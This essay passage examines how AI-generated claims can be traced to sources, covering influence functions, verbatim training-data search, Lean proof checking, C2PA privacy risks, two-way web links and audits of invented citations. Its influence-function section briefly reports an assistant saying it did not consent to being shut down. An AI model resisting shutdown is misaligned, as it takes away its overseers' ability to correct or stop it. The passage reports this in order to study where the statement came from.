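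For a real model, the main difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They approximated H with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds its part of H from much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC approximates a table of a trillion entries mainly by using two tables of a million entries each. They also had to calculate a gradient for every training passage they considered, so they could search only a fraction of the training data.

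The calculation estimates something narrower than the effect of retraining. The formula assumes that training ended at a single best set of parameters, but developers stop training large models before they reach one. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate what would happen if z had slightly more weight while the model stayed close to its current parameters and outputs.

The results can still be informative. When researchers looked for text that influenced an assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down, the top result for the largest model was a science-fiction scene about a computer named Hal. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results merely shared phrases with the statement, such as "continue existing".

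They also found that training text had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. "A 30% fall in deaths followed treatment with the drug" might therefore have little influence on a model completing "The drug cut deaths by".

### How accurate the estimates have become

Researchers test these methods by removing random sets of training examples, retraining the model, and comparing the real change with the predicted one. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training, instead of approximating it from the finished model. In a test that removed 1% of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results, while older methods did no better than chance.

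Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

| Method | Correlation with real retraining | Needs checkpoints from training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | Yes |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | Yes |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | No |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | No |

SOURCE uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, to approximate what MAGIC calculates in full. TrackStar compresses gradients so that it can handle very large datasets.

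MAGIC's accuracy is impressive, but it has to work back through the training run for each answer it explains. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation when there are many answers. Both accuracy tests also used fine-tuning, a short stage at the end of training. A model would more likely have learned a famous trial's result in pretraining, which uses far more text.

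Methods that need less computation can handle larger models. The software library presented in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several of them on a model with 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, and was on average 3.2 times as fast as its closest rival. But each speed test covered only 512 training passages, and a faster calculation does not make the estimates more accurate.

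### Why most facts have many partial sources

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions can find the source of a fact. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and checked whether it knew facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." They then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and without many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, perhaps because the second model could still infer the answer from related text or guess a common one.

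The researchers then took the facts that only the first model had learned and looked up the ten most influential sentences for each. With the best method, 26% of these sentences mentioned both names, compared with 35% for a model trained on a different collection. With a method related to EK-FAC, about two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the names, such as "Paris" without "France". Counting only sentences with both names is a little strict, because some sentences with one name were among those removed and may have helped teach the fact. Even so, an overseer who opened the top results would mostly find sentences that do not state the fact.

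Larger models do not solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite evidence that ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because the text that states a fact may not be the text the model learned it from. The trial's abstract might appear in the training data alongside a press release, 50 news stories and several reviews. Articles about similar drugs might also make 30% a likely figure. Removing any one of these would hardly change the answer, so each has a small influence. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages. A complete source list for the sentence could have hundreds of items,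 and the journal's retraction would cover only one of them.

### Matching the answer word for word

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, without estimating influence. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The largest model covered was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

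OLMoTrace can search this much text because its developers index the text in advance. They sort every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The software can then start from any point in the answer and find the longest stretch that matches the training data. It keeps long stretches that contain unusual words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

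In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a matching document, follow its link to the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer, and that users should not treat it as a citation. The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem in computer code, where renaming the variables broke a long match into short fragments that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

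If the assistant ran on OLMo and wrote "Deaths fell by 30% in the treated group", OLMoTrace could find the trial's abstract. But if 200 documents in the training data contained that sentence, the tool would pick ten at random, so the abstract would have a 5% chance of being included. If the assistant wrote "the drug cut deaths by 30%", the tool might find only news stories, or nothing. An influence function could in principle detect the abstract's effect on the reworded sentence, but much more slowly and less reliably.

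### Who can run these methods

OLMoTrace needs the full training data. Influence functions need the data and the model's parameters, and MAGIC also needs the training run. Companies that sell access to closed models generally release none of these, partly for commercial and legal reasons. Outsiders can download the parameters of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but not their checkpoints from pretraining, so they can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

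The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Creative Commons notes that such summaries may name only the larger sources, and that developers can withhold some details as trade secrets. An overseer could learn that a model's training data included a large web crawl, but not whether the crawl contained the drug trial.

A developer could run either method itself and show users the results. OLMoTrace would work for any company that has its own training data, and it can be useful without revealing whole documents. The overseer would then have to trust that the company's index covered all the data and that the company had not removed awkward matches.

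## The case for checking claims instead of their origins

An overseer with working links, registries, watermarks and run logs would still have to find out whether the drug cut deaths. Sceptics would put the effort into answering that question instead. They doubt that many people need detailed source trails, point out that a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and worry about the people whom provenance records expose.

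### Who needs links between exact passages

In *Project Xanadu*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls a San Francisco party in December 2024 where guests could try old computers running Xanadu. One screen showed the project's usual demonstration, the opening of Genesis with lines connecting the verses to quotations and commentary beside them. He found it "completely unreadable" because the lines crossed each other and often hid the text.

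Gwern's main complaint is about the choice of text, Genesis, so a better layout would not have won him over. Links between exact passages are useful for Genesis because scholars have commented on every line and tried to work out which older texts its editors combined. Hardly any other writing gets this treatment. Nelson laid out his own books by hand and could have put quoted passages beside his text, but Gwern saw none in the two he leafed through. Gwern's own site gained the feature only around 2023, when he wanted it for an analysis of a short story. He thinks Xanadu's designers should have taken scissors and glue to an ordinary magazine or manual to see whether linked passages improved it.

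Gwern also objects to addressing text by ranges of bytes, because authors keep rewriting text, while frames of film stay the same once shot. He would rather link to a meaningful unit, such as the paragraph with the main result, wherever it moves and however its wording changes. The objection is a little unfair to Xanadu, whose permanent addresses follow characters when they move, but those addresses can't follow a rewrite. If the trial's authors deleted the sentence about deaths and typed a clearer one, a link to the old characters would lead only to the old version, and an auditor may need the new one too.

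In Gwern's experience, readers mostly want links that keep working and a summary of each linked document. His site shows an abstract when readers hover over a link, and they can open more of the document from there.

But the same site is evidence that some of Nelson's ideas are useful. Gwern usually waits until he has several uses for a feature before adding it, and he has kept two that an overseer would want. Each page lists the pages that link to it, with the text around each link. He also keeps local copies of the documents he cites, so his links still work when the originals disappear. However, he controls his whole site, and he warns that spammers abuse two-way links on the open web.

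Auditors also read differently from the people Gwern has in mind. An auditor checking whether the colleague deleted "up to" has to compare exact words, as scholars of Genesis do. Few people read this way, but many others may depend on their findings.

Organising text may be getting easier. Gwern thinks many old hypertext ideas failed partly because they required too much work from authors, and that language models could revive those ideas by writing the summaries and expansions. This is a better argument for tools like Forethought's, which add structure to existing documents, than for rebuilding Xanadu.

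### Why a correct claim needs no pedigree

The sentence in the briefing is true if the drug cuts deaths by 30% and false if it doesn't, whether the colleague made it up or it carries a valid signature from the developer.

Mathematics offers the best example of checking a claim without regard to its origin. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes every definition and step in a formal notation. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, no matter who wrote the proof.

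In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The written version of the proof runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. They did not need a log of how the model found the proof, because the validity of the formal proof is something "a computer settles" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

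In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude's help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes his Lean proof as about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. A computer can check the proof, which is too long for any human referee to read.

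Work from a reputable source can also contain mistakes. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to translate a published human proof into Lean. The theorem supports a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. In 63 days the agents wrote 126,367 lines, and the work corrected some of the published proof's conditions and error bounds. Anyone who trusted the proof because of who wrote it and where it appeared would have missed these errors.

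### What the proof checker left to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal theorem, but not that the theorem matches the announced result. Douglas and colleagues on the Yang–Mills committee therefore compared the theorem's definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. The theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

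The drug trial could pose the same problem. Software can confirm that 1 − 140/200 is 30%, but it can't tell whether the 140 patients died or went to hospital. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, critics similarly disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one in OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

None of this is really an argument for provenance, since the committee could compare definitions in an anonymous proof just as well. In the dispute over credit, however, the committee found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction is based. Lean could not have detected this, because the missing credit does not affect whether the proof is valid. The omission matters to anyone who wants to know what the AI system contributed, even if an overseer who cares only about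 truth can ignore it.

Readers who don't repeat the checks also need a record of who did them and which version of the theorem they checked. The committee at first withheld the proof while reviewing it, so other mathematicians could not run Lean on it and had to rely on what OpenAI and the committee told them. When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, it marked each item as unassessed. OpenAI had also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, about half of them unverified at the time.

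### Claims that no program can check

Most claims about the world are much harder to check than a proof. To test the claim about deaths from scratch, the overseer would have to give the drug or a placebo to thousands of patients. She would probably look for other trials instead. If five good trials had found no effect, she could reject the claim without learning where the colleague got it.

But she can count those trials as separate evidence only if they are independent, which depends on where their data came from. Suppose she finds three reviews and a treatment guideline that all give a figure of 30%. If all four rely on the retracted trial, she has only one piece of evidence, and she needs their source trails to discover this.

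Other claims depend on testimony. If a report describes what a minister said in a private meeting, a reader needs to know whether the source was in the room. Even the trial's table is a kind of testimony, because fabricated death counts can add up correctly. Origin therefore matters most when the overseer cannot repeat the observation and has to decide whom to believe.

### How a record can expose a source

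The people whose testimony matters most may be in danger if others can identify them. WITNESS, a human rights group, has worked for more than 30 years with people who film abuses. It also helped shape C2PA and has co-chaired the coalition's task force on threats and harms (WITNESS, 2022). Its July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, uses seven scenarios to examine how people could misuse the standard.

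Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, quotes an example in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. Although she has used no AI, her name is still in the file when she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad.

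A more careful person could still be at risk. In the passages Masnick quotes, WITNESS describes a government that collects an activist photographer's manifests over several months. No single place, time or device identifier reveals much, but together they show the photographer's movements. Without any change to the standard, a government could also require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry verified credentials. Checking a file can also create a record of who looked at it.

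These scenarios are plausible, but they don't show how often such things happen. WITNESS isn't the only organization to raise these concerns. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the use of C2PA data to amplify surveillance as a possible harm and gives it mostly high ratings. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* reports that poor newsroom practices can disclose sensitive information about journalists in the field.

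WITNESS wants to keep the technology. Its *Trustworthy by Design* describes the report's launch, where Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust". In November, Castellanos and Santos (2026) wrote in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still carries no provenance information.

### What an AI label leaves out

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Masnick also objects that text watermarks reduce many kinds of AI use to the single question of whether someone used AI at all. A detector could flag both an essay that someone wrote in a second language and asked Claude to polish, and an essay that Claude wrote entirely. He expects people who dislike AI to use such results to accuse writers of cheating, and thinks second-language writers and some disabled people will suffer most.

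The EU's code of practice does not require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated. Anthropic marks that text anyway, and Masnick accepts that separating the different uses would be difficult. Stan (2026) notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a publisher can still run an article written entirely by AI without a label.

The objection is right about what a watermark can show, but his prediction about accusations is less certain. He concedes that lightly edited text is less likely to trigger a detector, and Anthropic currently gives only selected groups access to its detector.

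His objection is also in tension with WITNESS's. He points to a five-level scale of AI use as a better label, and a C2PA manifest can identify which paragraphs a model generated. Either would be fairer to the person who only wanted her grammar corrected, but a more detailed record of how people write reveals more to anyone monitoring them.

### Signing without giving a name

Cryptography can reduce this conflict by letting people prove something about a file without revealing who they are. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four methods. However, C2PA's main signatures rely on certificates, and an issuer can always recognise a certificate it has issued.

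| Method | Can checkers link a signer's files? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

A signer with a pseudonymous certificate vouches for her own key. An auditor can see that one person signed a series of files and judge her record, but no independent party confirms who she is or where she works. If someone identifies her once, they can connect her to every file she signed with that key.

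Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each signature, so an auditor who wants to count independent accounts can't tell whether 20 pictures came from one witness or 20. The issuer can still recognise each certificate. A court might therefore be able to trace a forger through the issuer, but a hostile government might find a journalist the same way.

A BBS signature lets someone reveal only selected facts from a signed credential. For example, a photographer could prove that she belongs to a news agency's trusted network without giving her name. An auditor then has some reason to trust the picture but cannot question the photographer or learn whether she has submitted fakes before.

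A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here it would show that the file is unaltered and that the signer had a valid certificate from a trusted authority. Paquin warns that showing the authority's name may let people infer the signer's organisation. The proof can hide the authority within a larger trusted group, but then the auditor learns even less. Paquin has built prototypes of both this method and BBS, but current C2PA checkers cannot read the anonymised files.

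Redacting the location from the manifest is simpler, but the auditor can no longer check where the picture came from. Redaction may also fail to protect the photographer. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns that a soft binding, such as a watermark or fingerprint, can lead back to an earlier manifest that still contains the deleted information.

AI output is often an easier case, because the overseer mainly needs to identify the company that runs the model. The company can sign the assistant's report in its own name without naming the user, just as Claude's watermark does not identify the user. Privacy becomes a problem again when the overseer needs the run log, which may contain a patient's questions or a whistleblower's draft.

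### Evidence that could change minds

Researchers could test Gwern's view with auditors instead of ordinary readers by planting errors in AI reports, such as a missing "up to" or a misquoted result. Half the auditors would get links between exact passages, and the other half would get summaries and ordinary working links. If both groups found the same errors in the same time, developers would have little reason to build the more detailed links. If the group with detailed links found many more errors, Gwern could still be right about most readers but not about auditors.

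A similar test could measure how much provenance helps people find false claims. One team would check a set of AI claims using any evidence except the claims' own citations and logs, and a second team would check the same claims with those included. Any extra errors the second team found would show what provenance adds. The difference would probably be close to zero for formal proofs and larger in medicine, where many documents may repeat the result of one trial.

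Documented cases of governments or employers identifying people through Content Credentials would strengthen WITNESS's privacy argument. C2PA's supporters could hire investigators to try to unmask volunteers who use redaction or one-use certificates, then publish the success rate. To test Masnick's prediction, researchers could count how many writers face accusations over text that a model had only corrected.

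## Whether two-way links can work between independent servers

The journal that retracted the drug trial, the research assistant's developer and the colleague who wrote the briefing probably keep their documents on three separate servers. Two-way links between those documents would require each server to store links made by strangers and update them whenever the strangers' documents change. The Web's designers left two-way links out, although many hypertext researchers of the early 1990s thought a system without them was useless.

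Berners-Lee's note on link direction found merit in both one-way and two-way links. In a companion note, *Building back-links*, he explained that he didn't require two-way links because a web whose parts have different capabilities "cannot insist on bidirectional links". For example, the publisher of a famous book that many people refer to may have no interest in maintaining its end of their links, or even in knowing who made them.

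For cases where reverse links matter, he described two ways to collect them. A background program could read every document in an area of the Web, build a database of the links, and send each server the ones that point to it. Phillip Hallam-Baker suggested that a browser requesting a page could report which page the reader had come from. Browsers later did this, but this method reveals a link only after someone has clicked on it.

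In September 1994, Frank Kappe of Graz University of Technology gave a seminar called "Hyper-G: Better than WWW" at CERN, where Berners-Lee had built the Web. The network engineer Brian Carpenter (2016) recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol* that Berners-Lee argued strongly that nobody could deploy two-way links with consistency checks on a large scale. Carpenter adds that "of course he was right", but Kappe had a running system and a detailed answer to the objection.

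### How Hyper-G stored a link

Hyper-G began in Graz in 1989, and the university had a prototype in use by January 1992. *The hierarchical hypermedia world of Hyper-G* (2025), a history with a working demonstration, explains that when an author uploaded a document, the server removed the link tags and stored each link as a separate database record. The record listed the linked stretch of text and the destination's identifier. When a reader requested the document, the server put the tags back.

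Because the database indexed both ends of each link, software could follow any link backwards. An author could also add a link to a file she couldn't edit, such as one on a CD-ROM. If someone deleted a document, the server could find and remove every link to it.

When a link connected documents on two servers, each server stored the link and a copy of the other document's description. In the drug example, the developer's server and the publisher's server would both store the link from the assistant's report to the trial.

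The two records have to stay identical. An early version of Hyper-G tried to guarantee this with a transaction across servers. The server making a change informed all the others involved, waited for each to acknowledge it, and then told them to make it permanent.

*A Scalable Architecture for Maintaining Referential Integrity in Distributed Information Systems* (Kappe, 1995) argues that requiring every linking server to be online before a document can change fails for popular documents. Suppose 1,000 servers link to a publisher's most-cited paper, and each is online 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them are online together is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the publisher could change the paper during roughly 23 minutes a year.

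### Spreading updates with p-flood

Kappe's solution was to let the servers' records differ temporarily. Each document has one home server, which makes changes immediately, and the other servers update their records later. The server that holds a link's starting document controls the link. Two servers can therefore never make conflicting changes to the same document or link, although a reader may briefly see an outdated link.

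An algorithm called p-flood spreads updates among the servers. It arranges them all in a circle, in an order that often puts servers in the same country next to each other. Every few minutes, each server sends its list of recent updates to an average of *p* others. One is always the next server in the circle, and the rest are random. If *p* is 1.5, a server sends the list to the next server every time and to one random server half the time.

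A server keeps each update until its neighbour acknowledges it. If the neighbour is offline, the random messages still carry the update to the servers beyond it.

Kappe simulated 1,000 servers. With *p* = 2, an update reached half of them in about four steps and 99% in seven, and the last server usually received it after 10 to 13 steps. If each step took five minutes, 99% of the servers would be up to date in 35 minutes. The time to reach 99% grew only with the logarithm of the number of servers. Without the random messages, reaching all 1,000 took about 500 steps.

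In another simulation, he kept a tenth of the servers offline for 50 steps. About 81% of the deliveries still arrived during that time, as expected when 90% of the updates can reach 90% of the servers. The rest arrived within a few steps after the missing servers came back online.

He also estimated that p-flood would send 150 MB a day across the whole network if each of the 1,000 servers had to notify other servers of ten changed documents or links a day and each message took 10 bytes. The total was about 0.005% of Internet traffic at the time.

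These results are a good answer to the objection that nobody could keep the links consistent, at least for thousands of servers. They are less convincing for the whole Web, because p-flood sends every update to every server. With a million servers making changes at the same rate, each would receive about 150 MB a day, nearly all of it about documents it had never linked to. Total traffic would be a million times Kappe's figure, for only a thousand times as many servers. Each server would also need an up-to-date list of all the others.

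p-flood also assumes that the servers are honest. Hyper-G's messages had no signatures, so a malicious server could have passed on false information about any other. Digital signatures would prevent that, but they would not stop a server from lying about its own documents.

### Why Hyper-G lost

Hyper-G lost to the Web largely for reasons unrelated to p-flood. In June 1996 it became a commercial product, HyperWave, which cost $3,600 for 30 users or $30,000 for unlimited users, while the Web's basic software was free. Even before that, an administrator had to email Graz for permission to download the server. The Computer History Museum's *Hyper-g* notes that Hyper-G had far more sophisticated hypertext features than the Web but took more time and money to set up. *Hyper-G/HyperWave* attributes the defeat to timing, because the Web was already growing explosively when the developers presented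 their system in 1995.

This evidence supports Berners-Lee's view about deployment, but not his view about engineering. A one-way link is useful as soon as one person publishes it, whereas a Hyper-G link to an ordinary web page worked in only one direction. Hyperwave is still on sale and has kept its two-way links, but the planned worldwide network of servers is gone.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *The Internet runs on Proposed Standards* argues that the Web's designers reduced hypertext to a minimal core and left others to add reverse links. Others have added them, but unevenly. In *What do we still lack?*, DeRose (2014) complains that features such as two-way links worked in several earlier systems but on the Web depend on the goodwill and skill of individual sites.

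### When strangers can write on your page

Bloggers were among the first to add reverse links to the Web, and they soon had a problem that Kappe's simulations did not cover. In 2002 the software company Six Apart introduced trackback. When one blogger cited another's post, her software sent the other blog the title, web address and an excerpt of her own post, and the other blog automatically displayed a link back to it.

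According to IndieWeb, a community of people who run their own websites, a blog that received a trackback was not expected to check whether the citing post linked to it. Anyone could therefore place a link on a popular blog by sending it a short message. Spammers wanted these links because they improved a site's rank in search results. The programmer Jeff Atwood writes in *The Day The Trackbacks Died* that he added four to eight new spam addresses to his blacklist every day before he gave up and disabled trackbacks.

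To measure the problem for *TrackBack Spam*, Bursztein, Lam and Mitchell (2009) ran a real computer security blog with just over 100 visitors a day. In about a year it received almost 10 million spam trackbacks, peaking at around 90,000 a day. The addresses they examined led to fake videos that tried to install malicious software. In April 2009, the filtering service Akismet reported blocking about 15 million spam trackbacks a day across the blogs it protected, compared with 1.8 million legitimate ones.

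Pingback, a successor to trackback, added a check that the citing page contained the link, but IndieWeb says spam "effectively destroyed" both. Webmention, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made a standard in 2017, keeps the check and specifies it more thoroughly.

Suppose the assistant's developer publishes the report on a public web page. Under W3C's *Webmention*, the developer's server looks on the trial's page for an address that accepts notifications, then sends the URLs of the report and the trial there. The publisher's server must fetch the report and check that it links to the trial before using the notification. The publisher can then display a link to the report or ignore it. If the developer later deletes the report, its server should send the notification again, and the publisher's server should remove the link when it finds the page gone.

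Webmention's check proves only that a link exists, and a spammer can easily put a real link on a worthless page. The Register (2016) reported that the standard did not directly address spam, and that little had appeared so far because few people used Webmention. Under Vouch, IndieWeb's proposed remedy, the sender names a third site that links to the sender and that the receiver already trusts. Checking links also lets an attacker make a server fetch pages of the attacker's choice. W3C recommends limits on these fetches, such as giving up after five seconds.

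Under W3C's web annotation standard, also from 2017, a critic stores her note on a server separate from the publisher's, with a record of the passage it refers to. Readers see the note if their software checks that server. The critic does not need the publisher's permission, and a spammer cannot force anything onto the publisher's page. But a reader who has not installed the software will not see the note about the retraction.

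### Asking the author's permission

The social network Mastodon runs on thousands of independent servers. When one user quotes another's post, the quoted author's server can issue a small file, called a stamp, that authorises the quotation. Other servers request this stamp before they show the quoted post, according to *Getting started with Mastodon's Quote Posts* (2025). According to Mastodon's documentation, software can list all the posts that quote a given post, and the quoted author can revoke an authorisation.

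This is a working two-way link between independent servers, and its developers have faced Kappe's choice between consistency and traffic. *Quote Post Implementation Issues*, written by one of them, explains that the server that asked for permission trusts the reply without checking the stamp, which reduces traffic. If the quoted author's server issues a faulty stamp, the quotation will appear on some servers but not others.

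Requiring permission to quote helps against harassment but is a poor basis for oversight, because a company that had published a false claim could revoke permission from everyone who quoted it critically. Xanadu's rules denied authors that power. People can also avoid the requirement by retyping a post or taking a screenshot, as *Pre-FEP*, Mastodon's draft proposal, concedes.

### Collecting the links afterwards

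Most of the Web now uses an approach close to Berners-Lee's background program. Search engines crawl billions of pages with one-way links and build an index that can be used to find which pages link to a given page. The cited site doesn't have to do anything, and the citing site only has to allow crawling.

Following links in reverse is especially useful for finding corrections, which are always newer than what they correct. *Surfing the Web Backwards* reports that reverse links often lead to more recent information than forward links do.

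A central index also has an advantage against spam. Bursztein and colleagues concluded that only defences that combine information from many blogs would work, because a spammer can send a few links to each of thousands of sites without flooding any one. They proposed that blogs register with a central authority, which would certify their signing keys and count the trackbacks each sent. Crossref already works a little like this, since only members can deposit references and each has a reputation to protect.

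A site that uses an index to find incoming links depends on whoever runs the index. After abandoning trackback, Atwood tried Google searches for pages that linked to his posts but was unhappy with the results. He switched to a list from the blog search company Technorati, which included only blogs that had joined, and regretted relying on another outside service.

But a reverse index doesn't have to belong to one large company. Constellation indexes links on the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky. Its developer, microcosm, reports that it has indexed more than 11 billion links and that other people run at least half a dozen copies. It can keep up with the whole network on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, using less than 2 GB of new storage a day, according to microcosm's *Constellation, Spacedust, Slingshot, UFOs*. It removes links when users delete their posts.

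Constellation is the best evidence that two-way links can be maintained with few resources, but its network makes the job unusually easy. The network publishes every public change in a single stream, so Constellation never has to crawl. An index of the open Web does have to crawl, and it misses any change made to a page since the crawler's last visit.

### Links that models guess or invent

All these systems need someone to make the first link. Language models could propose missing links, as Forethought's tool would do for the uncited sentence in the briefing. But even a fairly accurate model would produce many false links when searching a large collection. Suppose a million AI reports mention the drug and 1,000 of them rely on the retracted trial. A tool that finds 90% of those and wrongly links 1% of the others would propose 900 correct links and 9,990 false ones. Its list would help an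 editor decide what to check first, but sending a warning for every report on it would discredit thousands of sound reports.

Models also help people who want to create false links. The spam that Bursztein and colleagues collected was crude, with excerpts that averaged 5.8 words and often repeated the words in the web address, a pattern they thought a filter might use. A spammer with a current model could write a different, readable commentary on every trial in a journal, each with a real link that passes Webmention's check. The drug's manufacturer could use the same method to hide the retraction among a thousand approving pages. Signatures and membership rules would limit this by making each sender answerable for its links, but they would also shut out some honest critics whom nobody has vouched for.

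Engineers have therefore solved storage and indexing, and the delay in updating links is tolerable for many purposes. But they have not found an open system that reliably separates valuable criticism from spam when both come from strangers.

Private documents are the other gap, and a large one for AI output. A crawler can't read an answer in a private chat, and a Webmention fails if the publisher's server can't fetch the page containing the link. A developer can check its assistant's citations against new retractions without a reverse link, but the journal's editors still wouldn't learn how many people had relied on the trial.

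## Whether the recorded source supports the claim and shaped it

A link from the assistant's report to the drug trial can work in both directions and still be wrong. The cited paper may not exist, or it may not support the claim. It may also support the claim even though the model wrote the sentence from memory and attached the paper afterwards. Invented papers have had the most attention, but they are the easiest of these failures to detect.

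### Papers and court cases that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for invented works. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works are missing from all three, so the researchers used the share of untraceable titles before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary error and counted only the later increase above it as invented.

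By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers law and the social sciences. The researchers estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references across the four repositories in 2025. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references were later published in journals, about 85% of those references remained.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises another audit, published in *The Lancet*, that found far fewer fabrications. Topaz and colleagues checked 97 million biomedical references that had a DOI or a PubMed number and found 4,046 fabricated ones. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

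The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies one invented reference for every seven papers. That is roughly 40 times the rate that Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet*. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Topaz and colleagues could not count an invented reference that had no identifier, while Zhao and colleagues' method would count any increase in untraceable titles, even one caused by more citations of obscure reports. Both audits show a steep rise, but the true level is very uncertain.

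In smaller audits, people can check each case by hand. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed that 30 were invented. At one conference the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports 13 fabricated references in four of 50 survey papers about AI. The first version of that audit had extracted no citations from 16 papers, including three of those four. When an audit finds no fabricated references in a paper, the software may simply have failed to read the reference list.

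Automatic checkers also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

The databases used for these checks are getting worse too. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented paper would pass their test if enough authors copied the citation.

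Courts have the same problem with invented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases by 23 November. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

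The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he finds some cases late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 counts from the current total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, so he has apparently added about 230 pre-2026 cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters could also rise as he finds more cases.

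Still, better tools should fix this failure first, because software can look up a case. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the service shows only that a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

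### Real sources that do not support the claim

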